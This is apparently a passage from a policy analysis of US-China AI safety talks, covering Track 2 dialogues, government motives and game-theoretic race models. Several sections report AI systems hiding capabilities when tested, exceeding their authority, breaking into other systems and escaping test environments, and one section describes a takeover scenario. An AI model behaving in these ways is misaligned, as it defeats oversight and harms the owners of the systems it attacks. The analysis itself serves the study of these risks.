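The scholars' agreement came before the presidents', and Brookings says the teams worked quietly partly to help their governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. This does not establish that the scholars wrote the presidents' sentence. Officials had discussed the danger of a computer starting a nuclear war when they met in Geneva, and they could have reached the same idea there without help. The promise was also easy to make, since few leaders would want to let a machine make that decision.

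Proving that the scholars influenced the Lima statement would require a draft that passed from them to the negotiators, or a negotiator who remembered using their work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS had good reason to mention such a link when he wrote about the statement in the centre's June 2026 collection. He called it an important consensus between the two presidents but did not credit the scholars' dialogue. He described Track 2 as a "supplementary channel" that builds expert agreement, which can "eventually support official talks". That seems to describe 2024 too. The scholars had shown that experts from both countries could accept the principle, which may have made it look safer to propose.

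Sun also suggests that the two governments could extend the principle to other strategic weapons, and that scholars in Track 2 talks could start by working out which weapons to include. The scholars could also divide a nuclear crisis into stages and look for the risks AI would add at each one. These tasks suit unofficial talks because a general who discussed them officially might reveal his country's plans.

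Even scholars can reveal too much in these talks. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or disclose how advanced their own country's systems are. They therefore recommend subjects such as red lines, lessons from regulation, and tests for whether a model could evade oversight. They also cite a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager that qualifies the result of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, knowing more about a rival's capability increases the danger only if a small lead makes a country much more likely to win.

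### A visit about one danger

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren visited Shanghai and then Beijing from 22 to 28 April 2026 to talk only about loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers might supervise systems too complex for people to check unaided, by monitoring them in several layers, studying their internal workings and using other AI systems to help.

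Kelly brought indications and warning, a method from intelligence work. Analysts decide beforehand which signs would probably come before a crisis, then watch for them. For example, an AI system might delete its own logs or look for computers outside its test before it escaped. If engineers in both countries watched for the same signs, they could compare what they saw without first agreeing on why AI systems misbehave.

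Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue that would serve both countries, and that if Americans stayed away, others would build the frameworks. But they do not name their Chinese counterparts or report what any of them said, and they had gone to China to make the case for such a dialogue. Their conclusion is good evidence that Chinese researchers and officials were willing to discuss loss of control with them, but weaker evidence of what those people believed.

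The three visitors were preparing for a discussion of AI that their government had already decided to hold at the May summit. A newspaper profile of Bessent, published while they were still in China, confirmed that AI was on the agenda and said that the administration was monitoring the risk of runaway systems.

### Research agendas and calls for limits

In the Singapore Consensus, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed in April 2025 on priorities for technical research, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua compared such work with nuclear safety to explain why rivals might support it. "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries," he told Euronews (2025).

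The experts met again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as having become, by then, a major practical problem for safety testing. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to understand. The new edition calls for tests that still work in these conditions. It also gives more space than the previous edition to helping society cope when prevention fails.

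Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the steering committee. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few other joint texts have drawn so many people from competing companies, probably because this one is about what to study, and an engineer can support better tests without promising that her employer will stop training a model that fails them.

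Casper and Mindermann argue that, except for sensitive intellectual property, a country can share much of this research while losing little or no competitive advantage. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, part of what's missing is incentives and accountability, which a research agenda can't provide.

Other public appeals ask governments for more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on clear and verifiable limits, and covers engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment as well as the loss of meaningful human control. Zeng Yi, who had signed the Beijing red lines, supports it. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 goes further and asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public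 strongly supports building it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, is also on the Singapore steering committee, so his support for shared research doesn't mean he thinks research is enough.

### What the signatures say about the two states

Participants chose to attend or the organisers chose them, so scientists who dismiss the risk of runaway AI were unlikely to spend three days in Venice drafting a statement about it. The same people also kept returning. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five IDAIS statements and helped to steer the Singapore report. The texts therefore express one group's view, repeated as the technology changed, and should not each be counted as new evidence of agreement between the two countries. The Singapore contributors also state that they speak only for themselves.

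A warm reception from officials may mean little for policy. In March 2024, by the organisers' account, Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the red lines. That enthusiasm did not carry over to the Geneva talks in May, where Chinese negotiators reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic. These may not have been the same officials, and it is easier to praise visiting scientists than to make concessions to a rival government.

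The two governments also passed up an early chance to support verification and an international body, both of which scientists from the two countries had been requesting since Venice. On 21 September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for standards, ways to verify compliance and possibly an international institution for frontier AI. China and the United States did not join, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They may have preferred to deal with each other directly at the summit three days later.

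Defenders of the meetings claim only that scientists, though they can't commit their governments, can give officials words, contacts and evidence to use when politics allows. The Lima statement is the best example, with the limits already described. The glossary is another, since it covers terms that an incident channel will need.

The channel itself is a less convincing example. The Venice group asked national authorities to agree on incident reporting, but the idea of an emergency line had already come up at Woodside ten months earlier. The scientists didn't originate the idea, though they may have helped keep it under discussion.

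Some Chinese scientists also reach their leaders without any international dialogue. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. A year later, Xi spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control" in a speech that MIRI quotes.

In September 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had noted recent remarks by people in the American AI industry, and called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He was answering a question about public warnings from researchers and executives, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Expert opinion in one country can therefore reach official statements in the other through the news, without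 private meetings. Guo used the warnings to argue for a global framework with the United Nations in the main role, which Beijing already wanted.

The signatures are probably stronger evidence about Beijing than about Washington. When the head of a Chinese AI company signs a statement of red lines in Beijing alongside a former vice foreign minister, he is presumably confident that the authorities don't object. An American professor doesn't need that confidence to sign, so his signature is almost no evidence of what the White House thinks. Even in China's case, the signatures are evidence only that the government permits its scientists to warn about uncontrolled AI. It may do so because it shares their fear, because the warnings make China look responsible, or because they commit it to nothing.

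## Whether fear of uncontrolled AI explains the talks

Scientists from both countries have named loss of control as a danger, but their governments may be meeting for other reasons. They may mainly fear that terrorists or criminals will get hold of powerful models, or that one side will mistake the other's accident for an attack. AI may have been a convenient subject for two presidents who were already meeting about trade. Beijing may also hope to slow the United States, which leads in AI, or to get it to loosen export controls.

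Several of these motives could be driving the talks at once, and the two governments need not have the same ones. But the timing, topics and duration of the talks should differ depending on the motive.

| Main motive | When talks should start or speed up | What officials should discuss | How long talks should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of uncontrolled AI | After a system escapes or resists its operators | Containment, shutdown, the pace of development | Through trade disputes, until engineers solve the problem |
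| Fear of misuse by non-state actors | When a new model makes serious crime much easier | Who can obtain a model, how to protect networks | As long as dangerous models can spread |
| Fear that an accident will look like an attack | After a scare, or as tension rises | Contact points, warnings, evidence | Longest when relations are bad |
| The politics of trade summits | Shortly before the leaders meet | Whatever both can announce cheaply | As long as the trade truce |
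| Beijing's wish to slow the leader or loosen controls | When China is behind or expects new restrictions | Chips, limits on American laboratories | Until Beijing gets relief or stops hoping for it |

### Testing the explanations on the record

The timing of the talks best fits the summit calendar. The Geneva talks of May 2024 followed from a promise made at the Woodside summit, and no AI system had recently escaped control. The 2026 talks came out of the Beijing summit in May but began during trade consultations in September, only four days before Xi reached the White House.

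The two governments did not meet over the summer, though the Hugging Face break-in in July should have hurried them along if fear of uncontrolled AI was driving them. A week before the September summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that a stalemate over the agenda had made a meeting before the summit "entirely unlikely". The governments did meet within days, before the summit. Kennedy also suspected that having few guardrails suited both presidents.

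Still, a summit only gives officials a deadline, and they had to choose AI from many possible subjects. The most likely reason they chose it is the alarm over Mythos, which Anthropic announced five weeks before the Beijing summit. Governments were worried about what people could do with Mythos, which supports the misuse explanation. Scholars had also helped prepare the subject. In Munich in February, experts from Tsinghua CISS and Brookings discussed misuse by non-state actors, according to a Tsinghua CISS report of March 2026. The report includes an essay on whether China and the United States could contain the danger.

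The topics officials discussed have changed over time. In Geneva, the Chinese side turned to export controls, as the last row of the table predicts. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the talks' failure to mismatched delegations, since Beijing's had come to get the controls lifted.

The Americans initially focused on misuse in 2026. Before the September talks, they wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that laboratories in both countries might "police themselves", according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes. By November, Bessent had widened the agenda to include testing, human judgment and the prevention of misunderstandings. These additions followed the summer's incidents, and that timing is the best evidence in the record that fear of uncontrolled AI has influenced the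 talks. But Bessent could also have wanted better testing to find out which models would help a criminal.

The incident channel is consistent with almost every explanation for the talks. It would help with a runaway agent and with a misunderstanding, and it gave the presidents something easy to announce. The messages the two sides send through it will be better evidence of their motives. If they mostly exchange warnings about stolen models and criminal groups, misuse is probably the main concern.

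There is less evidence on how long the talks will last. The first dialogue ended after one round, partly because the incoming Trump team had little interest in it. The second has survived more friction. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over the summer, and Washington tightened its chip rules again on 16 November. It now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could use them remotely, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

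Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks at that meeting anyway, which counts against the idea that Beijing offers safety talks only in exchange for chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests a subtler motive in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. She thinks China needs to stop a spiral of new export controls and Trump is its best hope. Talking about AI would then be one way of keeping him friendly. This motive is plausible, but it is hard to test because it would explain almost anything Beijing did except leaving the talks.

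A better test will come if the trade truce lapses in January. If the AI talks continue through a new tariff war, trade politics can't be the main reason they continue. Until then, the summit calendar best explains when the governments met, and misuse best explains why AI returned to their agenda. Fear of uncontrolled AI explains some of what they have added to it since.

### What Beijing appears to fear

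Xi gave his clearest public statement on the subject on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI safety was one of the four main parts of the speech, according to Xiao. Xi wanted countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent malicious use, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The break-in at Hugging Face had ended only four days earlier, probably too late to have influenced the speech. Xi's concern therefore seems to predate the incident that made many Americans take the danger seriously.

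The speech is weaker evidence of how much he worries. Headlines focused on openness, and "human control" can mean several things. Kyle Chan of Brookings puts more weight on the trend. He told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control was appearing more often in Chinese speeches and documents, and that Beijing was watching the American incidents very closely.

The other text Americans cite is the September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which the Los Angeles Times read as a warning about runaway AI. A US official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. But the article is mostly about people who use AI against China. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) translates its title as a call to build "a strong security barrier" for AI.

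Chen lists six risks, which the financial news site JRJ sets out at length in Chinese:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and weaken the Party's hold on public opinion.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen names two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign intelligence agencies can collect secrets on a larger scale, and careless Chinese users send data abroad.
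- Countries that lead in AI use national security as a pretext for restricting technology and monopolising standards.
- AI is outrunning the law. Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible.
- AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will have the initiative.

None of the six risks Chen lists is an AI system escaping human control, and the fourth is a complaint about American policy. He comes closest when he remarks that an outsider could hijack popular open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters", that control a user's device, but the danger there is the person who takes over the agent. If American officials read the article as a sign that Beijing shares their fear of runaway AI, they were reading that into it, unless they had other information.

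Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reached the opposite conclusion to the official's. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, he said Beijing was approaching the talks as a matter of rivalry, not as a shared humanitarian mission. He expected it never to trade political security for an international safety agreement. Gao's reading fits Chen's article well, but a security minister would naturally write about enemies. Chen should not be taken to speak for the cyberspace regulator, whose officials do warn about models that escape their tests.

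Chinese safety research is better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. In October, Hu Naying of the state research academy CAICT wrote for Xinhua that CAICT had tried to reproduce the behaviour that American companies had disclosed. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models did exceed their authority and attack real systems.

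Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove a general loss of control, let alone consciousness, and that developers had switched off public safeguards in some of the tests. But she also described a gap between models' abilities and the controls on them, and wanted China to act before the danger spread. She noted that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting its connection. This kind of evidence is the most likely to persuade Beijing, because its own engineers produced it. It is unclear whether Hu's superiors share her view, but Xinhua's decision to publish it suggests that they don't object.

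### What Washington appears to fear

The Trump administration changed course in June 2026, issuing an executive order on AI security and a presidential memorandum. By late summer it was supporting a federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. The framework's text is secret. It is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system. The government also used other powers on 12 June to order Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos and Fable, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until the government lifted the order on that model.

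A government that dismissed all AI dangers would probably not have done this. But an order that keeps foreigners away from a model guards against what they might do with it. Xiao describes the June documents similarly, as putting AI safety inside a national security framework whose concerns include cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use. The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models. Washington had considered acting against them, but American technology companies objected. The exemption leaves a large gap in a policy against misuse, which suggests that commercial pressure can outweigh fear of either misuse or loss of control.

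Trump has been far more dismissive. In September he called the growing concern about AI dangers a "hoax" and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also claimed that a conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased only China. Some of this was aimed at domestic opponents, so it may be a poor guide to what he tells Xi. But he took a similar line in a speech on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, opposing global rules that might constrain AI while Xi asked for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same speech, he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

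His officials disagree among themselves. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything. By September some had changed their minds, but others still doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. The evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI unites the US government is therefore poor. There is better evidence that the government fears the misuse of powerful models, and that a faction around Bessent wants to talk to Beijing about both dangers.

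### From shared fear to a negotiated solution

Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". Chan thinks Beijing is increasingly willing to discuss an agreement, and connects this to its falling behind American companies. Remler objects that it would be a huge leap from fearing an uncontrollable AI to wanting a negotiated answer. This does not directly contradict Singer or Chan. A government can fear a danger and still prefer to deal with it through its own rules, research or spies.

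Sullivan explains why Beijing might prefer that. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some grounds for this, because if both countries stopped training larger models, China would remain second for as long as the pause lasted. It would also have to trust that Washington was not using the time to tighten its control over chips.

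Americans also suspect a trap. Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains concessions that Washington later regrets, as many Americans now think happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. A different kind of limit, a ceiling that only American models had reached, would justify this suspicion, because Chinese companies could keep improving until they caught up.

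The trap objection is therefore strongest against agreements that cap what a country may build. It is weaker against exchanges of test methods or warnings, which leave each country's position roughly unchanged. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue limited to such exchanges. They point out that neither president made keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions conditional on the other doing so. Each thought it wise for his own reasons, and their officials negotiated only when and how to announce it.

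This partly answers Remler, because two governments can cooperate without negotiating limits. But it also lowers the standard of success. If each side does only what it would have done alone, the talks can spread good ideas and reduce misunderstandings, but they can't stop a race that both sides would rather avoid. Singer's argument is similarly limited, because he proposes guardrails against "misuse cases that neither government can contain alone". His article better supports talks about misuse than a bargain over uncontrolled AI.

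### If the danger comes from American laboratories

Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. If Beijing also believes this privately, as the Center for American Progress suspects, it has a strong reason to talk. It can inspect Chinese laboratories at any time, but it can learn what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic only from those companies, from Washington or by spying.

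The same belief makes the interest less mutual. If nearly all the risk came from American companies, Washington could remove most of it alone by regulating them, and Beijing would have little to offer in return for what it asked. American officials might then take Beijing's concern as a demand that only the United States slow down.

They would also have trouble telling whether the concern was sincere, because China would make the same request whether it feared American laboratories or wanted time to catch up. For example, in its conditions for the September talks, the broadcaster CCTV argued that Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. That could be a sensible precaution or a way to burden a competitor. The Center for American Progress finds that the United States is already doing much of this. State attorneys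 general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

Beijing could make its concern more credible by asking for information such as incident reports and test results, which would show how dangerous American models were but do little to help Chinese companies build better ones. Accepting the same audits for Chinese laboratories would be even more convincing. Hu's article is mildly encouraging on this point, since she wants China to test its own highly autonomous models independently before release.

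The interest could become more mutual in two ways. Chinese models are improving, and Kimi K3 has already got around the barriers of a test environment, so Washington may soon have as much reason to worry about Chinese laboratories as Beijing has to worry about American ones. And if US companies are rushing because they fear being overtaken by China, Chinese restraint would make American laboratories safer, which would give Beijing something to offer. On balance, the asymmetry strengthens China's reason to seek information and weakens the case for equal limits, at least while the American lead lasts.

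### The argument that a lead is the route to safety

Many Americans think AI safety depends on the US keeping its lead. On 8 September, when asked about a pause, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that "you cannot do safety from second place."

Anthropic argued in a May policy memo, summarised by the news site Domino Theory, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country that is well ahead has room to be careful. This agrees with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. Chris McGuire adds that a large lead would let Washington write the rules it thinks best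 and then press China to adopt them. He therefore wants tighter export controls alongside a narrow safety dialogue. Bessent said in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead.

Paul Triolo replies that the policy undermines the dialogue it is supposed to support, because publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls export controls "an act of aggression". He thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two subjects separate.

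A lead buys time, but it improves safety only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful. American companies were ahead of their Chinese rivals in July 2026, and their agents still broke into other people's systems. Those companies also compete with one another, so a wider gap with China would not stop OpenAI from hurrying to beat Anthropic. If the leader refuses to pause because its rival won't, as Bessent does, it is hard to say how large a lead would be enough.

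Anthropic answers that the lead and a slower pace belong together. The company also supports a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its speed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that American companies, the United States and other democracies work together on this, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Such coordination would use some of the lead for safety without waiting for Beijing, but Beijing would still fear an accident in an American laboratory. Bessent's refusal does not necessarily rule out a deal. The Center for American Progress notes that he refused on the assumption that China would not cooperate, so a credible Chinese offer might change his mind, though perhaps nothing would.

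## Whether cooperation would end if AI became controllable

Bessent refused to pause a race in which AI might still escape its operators. If engineers removed that possibility, the United States and China might lose their reason to talk about AI at all. This worry can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. The talks rest on fear of uncontrolled AI.
2. Solving intent alignment would remove that fear.
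3. No remaining danger would give the two countries an equal reason to cooperate.
4. Cooperation would therefore end.

The argument's first step is only partly true, because the summit calendar and concern about misuse explain more of the talks than fear of losing control of AI does. But the argument could still matter for whatever part of the talks depends on that fear.

Few people defend all four steps of the argument. Kelly and colleagues come close to the first, because they built their case for common cause on loss of control. The Center for American Progress writes that rivals do not need mutual trust for serious talks, only an understanding of how severe the risks of losing control are. On that view, fear of losing control is sufficient for talks, but the think tank does not claim that it is necessary, which the argument requires.

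Others reject the argument. Besides loss of control, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names the dangers that a rival may overtake a country and that the race may start a war. A country could face both even if AI systems were perfectly obedient. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to obey the people who run them, and expects such systems to spread. Someone would eventually order one to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever did this first would probably win. Herd hopes that governments will foresee this and, out of fear of each other's obedient AI, cooperate by declaring a global moratorium and sharing the benefits of the systems they already have.

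### What "solved" could mean

Whether solving intent alignment would remove the fear depends on who has the solution, whether they use it and whether anyone else can tell.

If only American laboratories had a reliable method of controlling AI, Washington would still have reason to fear that Chinese systems could escape and break into American hospitals. It would also have to decide whether to share the method. In the version of the earlier worked example where each racer brings its own risk, suppose that an American race now adds none while a Chinese one carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. China does best by holding back and the United States by racing, so the United States gets 5 and China gets 0. If Washington shared the method, both would race safely and get 1 each. But if China were going to race anyway, Washington's expected payoff would be −1.1 if it kept the method to itself and 1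 if it shared it. A government with the only solution therefore has a selfish reason to share it if it expects its rival to race without one.

The argument that cooperation would end concerns the case in which both countries have a method for controlling AI, use it, and know that the other does too. Neither would then need to fear a runaway system from the other's laboratories.

The United States and China might instead both have a method for controlling AI but be unable to check each other's. Each would then still fear the other's AI, even though the danger was gone, and they would still have a reason to exchange test results. Mistaken beliefs can also make a race worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

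A method for controlling AI might also work but slow development down. Suppose two racing countries get 1 each if both use the method, while one that secretly skips it gets 2 if nothing goes wrong and −20 in a catastrophe. Skipping it gives a better expected result if the risk of catastrophe is below about 4.5%. A country might skip the method because it believes that slowing down for safety checks would make it vulnerable, reasoning that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous behaviour into account when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The game was simplified, but the result suggests that a country could have a safe method and still not use it. Two governments in this position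 would have good reason to agree that both should use the method.

Finally, a method might make AI obedient without preventing bad orders. Intent alignment means only this kind of obedience, so the problem would remain even in the case that best suits the argument. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* points out that a method for directing AI towards everyone's flourishing would also work for any other goal. Herd thinks that an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that shares humanity's values, and that the people in charge will prefer it because they like their own values better. A reader of Herd's post replied that a superhuman adviser would at least warn its owner if treating the contest as winner-take-all would end in disaster. It might, but the owner could ignore the warning and ask it how to win.

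Loss of control has four senses, and the table shows what would happen to each.

| Version of "solved" | Runaway | Delegation | Proliferation | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side has it | Gone from that side's systems | Remains | Remains | Smaller for that side's own systems |
| Both have it and know it | Gone | Remains and may grow | Remains | Smaller at home, but foreign systems remain a threat |
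| Both have it but cannot check the other's | Gone, though the fear remains | Remains | Remains | As above |
| It works but slows development | Remains wherever a racer skips it | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| It covers obedience but not bad orders | Gone | Remains and may grow | Remains and may grow | Remains if a rival gives the orders |

If AI became controllable, only the runaway sense of "loss of control" could disappear completely. Commanders may delegate more decisions to machines they trust, and proliferation may become more dangerous because a controllable model is more useful to a criminal. The Communist Party would gain some political control, since a Chinese chatbot that reliably followed its operator's rules would stop answering forbidden questions. But an American intelligence service could still direct an equally controllable system at the Chinese public.

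### Restraint without a catastrophe

Cooperation would not necessarily end even in the case that best suits the argument. A danger that gives the two countries less reason to cooperate may still be enough for them to set up an incident channel, which is a much smaller commitment than a pause. Rivals can also have a common interest without any shared danger.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows that both countries can gain from cooperating even when there is no risk of catastrophe. Both race and get a payoff of 1 each, but they would prefer to both hold back and get 3, because racing takes money and effort that they could use for something else.

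They can get 3 in each round if the contest repeats and each is willing to punish the other. Suppose each country holds back until its rival races, and then races in every later round. If the chance that the contest continues after each round is δ, a country that holds back can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). One that races first gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

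If the chance of another round, δ, is 0.75, the contest lasts four rounds on average, and restraint is worth 12 while cheating is worth 8. If δ is 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3. If each new generation of frontier models counts as a round, δ may seem well above one half.

But a decisive first win would break this arrangement, because a defeated country cannot retaliate. Suppose a country that cheats has a chance w of winning for good, after which it gets 5 in every round instead of 1. Restraint then requires the chance of another round, δ, to be at least 0.5/(1 − w). If w is 25%, the threshold rises to about 67%. If w is 50% or more, restraint fails at any δ below 100%.

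Cooperation would also fail if cheating could never be detected, because nothing would deter it. If a cheat has a chance d of being caught in each round, and keeps getting 5 until then, δ must be at least 1/(1 + d) for cooperation to hold. At d = 25%, the threshold is 80%. Under permanent retaliation, one mistaken accusation would also end restraint for good.

Sources disagree about how likely a decisive win would be. Herd treats the contest as a one-time prisoner's dilemma in which the first to attack wins. One reader thought this contradicted Herd's view that the first country with such an AI would struggle to stop others from building their own, since an attack that could defeat everyone could surely stop them too. Herd answered that an attack might succeed but still be difficult and bloody, so leaders might delay it until it was even bloodier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of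 an AI Race* reports the view that spying could make any lead short-lived. If so, a decisive win would be unlikely (w would be low) and the contest would continue.

Solving the control problem would probably change both w and d. An obedient system makes a lead easier to use, which raises w, but it could also make cheating easier to catch. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes, but advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. Neither government could safely give that work to a system that might deceive it. It is hard to say whether controllable AI would do more to enforce restraint or to tempt countries to abandon it.

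### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far we have assumed that each country considers only its own payoff. In the 1980s, the political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that states also care who gains more from cooperation, because a partner that grows stronger may later become an enemy.

Suppose a country adds k times its lead over its rival to its own payoff, or subtracts k times its deficit if it is behind. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, because neither side is ahead, but racing while its rival holds back is now worth 5 + 5k. For restraint to hold, the chance of another round must be at least 69% if k is 0.5, and at least 78% if k is 1. If a country cares only about the gap, mutual restraint is worth no more to it than mutual racing, so repeated play cannot sustain restraint.

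An unequal bargain is less attractive to the side that gains less. A pause that preserves the American lead might be worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. If k is 1, China values that pause at 0 and would rather race, which is worth 1, even though the pause would double its own payoff. This is one possible explanation for Beijing's suspicion of limits that would keep it in second place.

Robert Powell later argued that how much states care about relative gains depends on whether a rival could profitably use its gains for war. Duncan Snidal argued that the concern weakens as more states take part, since a loss to one partner matters less when there are several others. The race between the United States and China is close to a two-state contest, where the concern is strongest, and controllable AI would be easier to turn into military force. Concern about relative gains therefore gives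 the four-step argument some support, though it suggests that cooperation would become harder rather than end.

### Safer systems and bolder rivals

Making AI safer could also lead rivals to take more risk before anyone has fully solved the control problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, and it may move up a level at the end of the round. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them, from 0 to 1.

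In the model's numerical example, one state is at the second level, its rival is at the first, and e is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both can hold off while the gap lasts. Between 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind waits. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is risk compensation, like driving faster because the car has better brakes.

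Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the total risk. A state at the third level has mastered the technology completely and can't cause a disaster, but it also has no reason to wait. It deploys at full power and wins the race. Later retaliation could not prevent this, because winning ends the contest.

A similar problem can arise in the worked example. If a single shared risk falls from 10% to 5%, it drops below the 8% needed for mutual restraint to be stable. Two countries that had been holding back, with a payoff of 3 each, might then race, with an expected payoff of about −0.05 each, even though half of the original risk remains. The same may happen with weapons. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety could persuade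 governments to use them while substantial risks remain.

Hostility makes this problem less likely because bitter rivals may already be willing to deploy the most dangerous versions of their AI. Making those versions safer then reduces the risk without changing what either country deploys. If the United States and China are racing regardless of the danger, they have less to fear from shared safety research than two more cautious countries would.

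The model also complicates Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. As support, the company noted that only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026). *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, that state waits, and a close race is more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance, it gambles, and the danger falls when it catches up. Kimi K3 suggests that China is close enough to take the second case seriously.

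### Whether joint safety work removes its own basis

If the United States and China are talking because they fear uncontrolled AI, successful joint safety research could remove their reason to talk. The harm from that depends on whether they are already racing. In the example with a 10% shared risk, two countries that are racing can expect −1.1 each, and removing the risk raises this to 1. Two countries that are holding back get 3 each, which could fall to 1 if removing the risk led them to race. The United States and China are racing, so for now joint safety research would probably help them, even if it eventually removed a reason to talk.

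The Center for American Progress proposes publishing alignment and control research, and wants the US and Chinese governments to jointly declare such work an "existentially important public good". It sees a further benefit in publishing American research if developers build the results into Chinese open-weight models. But it limits the proposal to alignment and control because of China's record of appropriating foreign technology.

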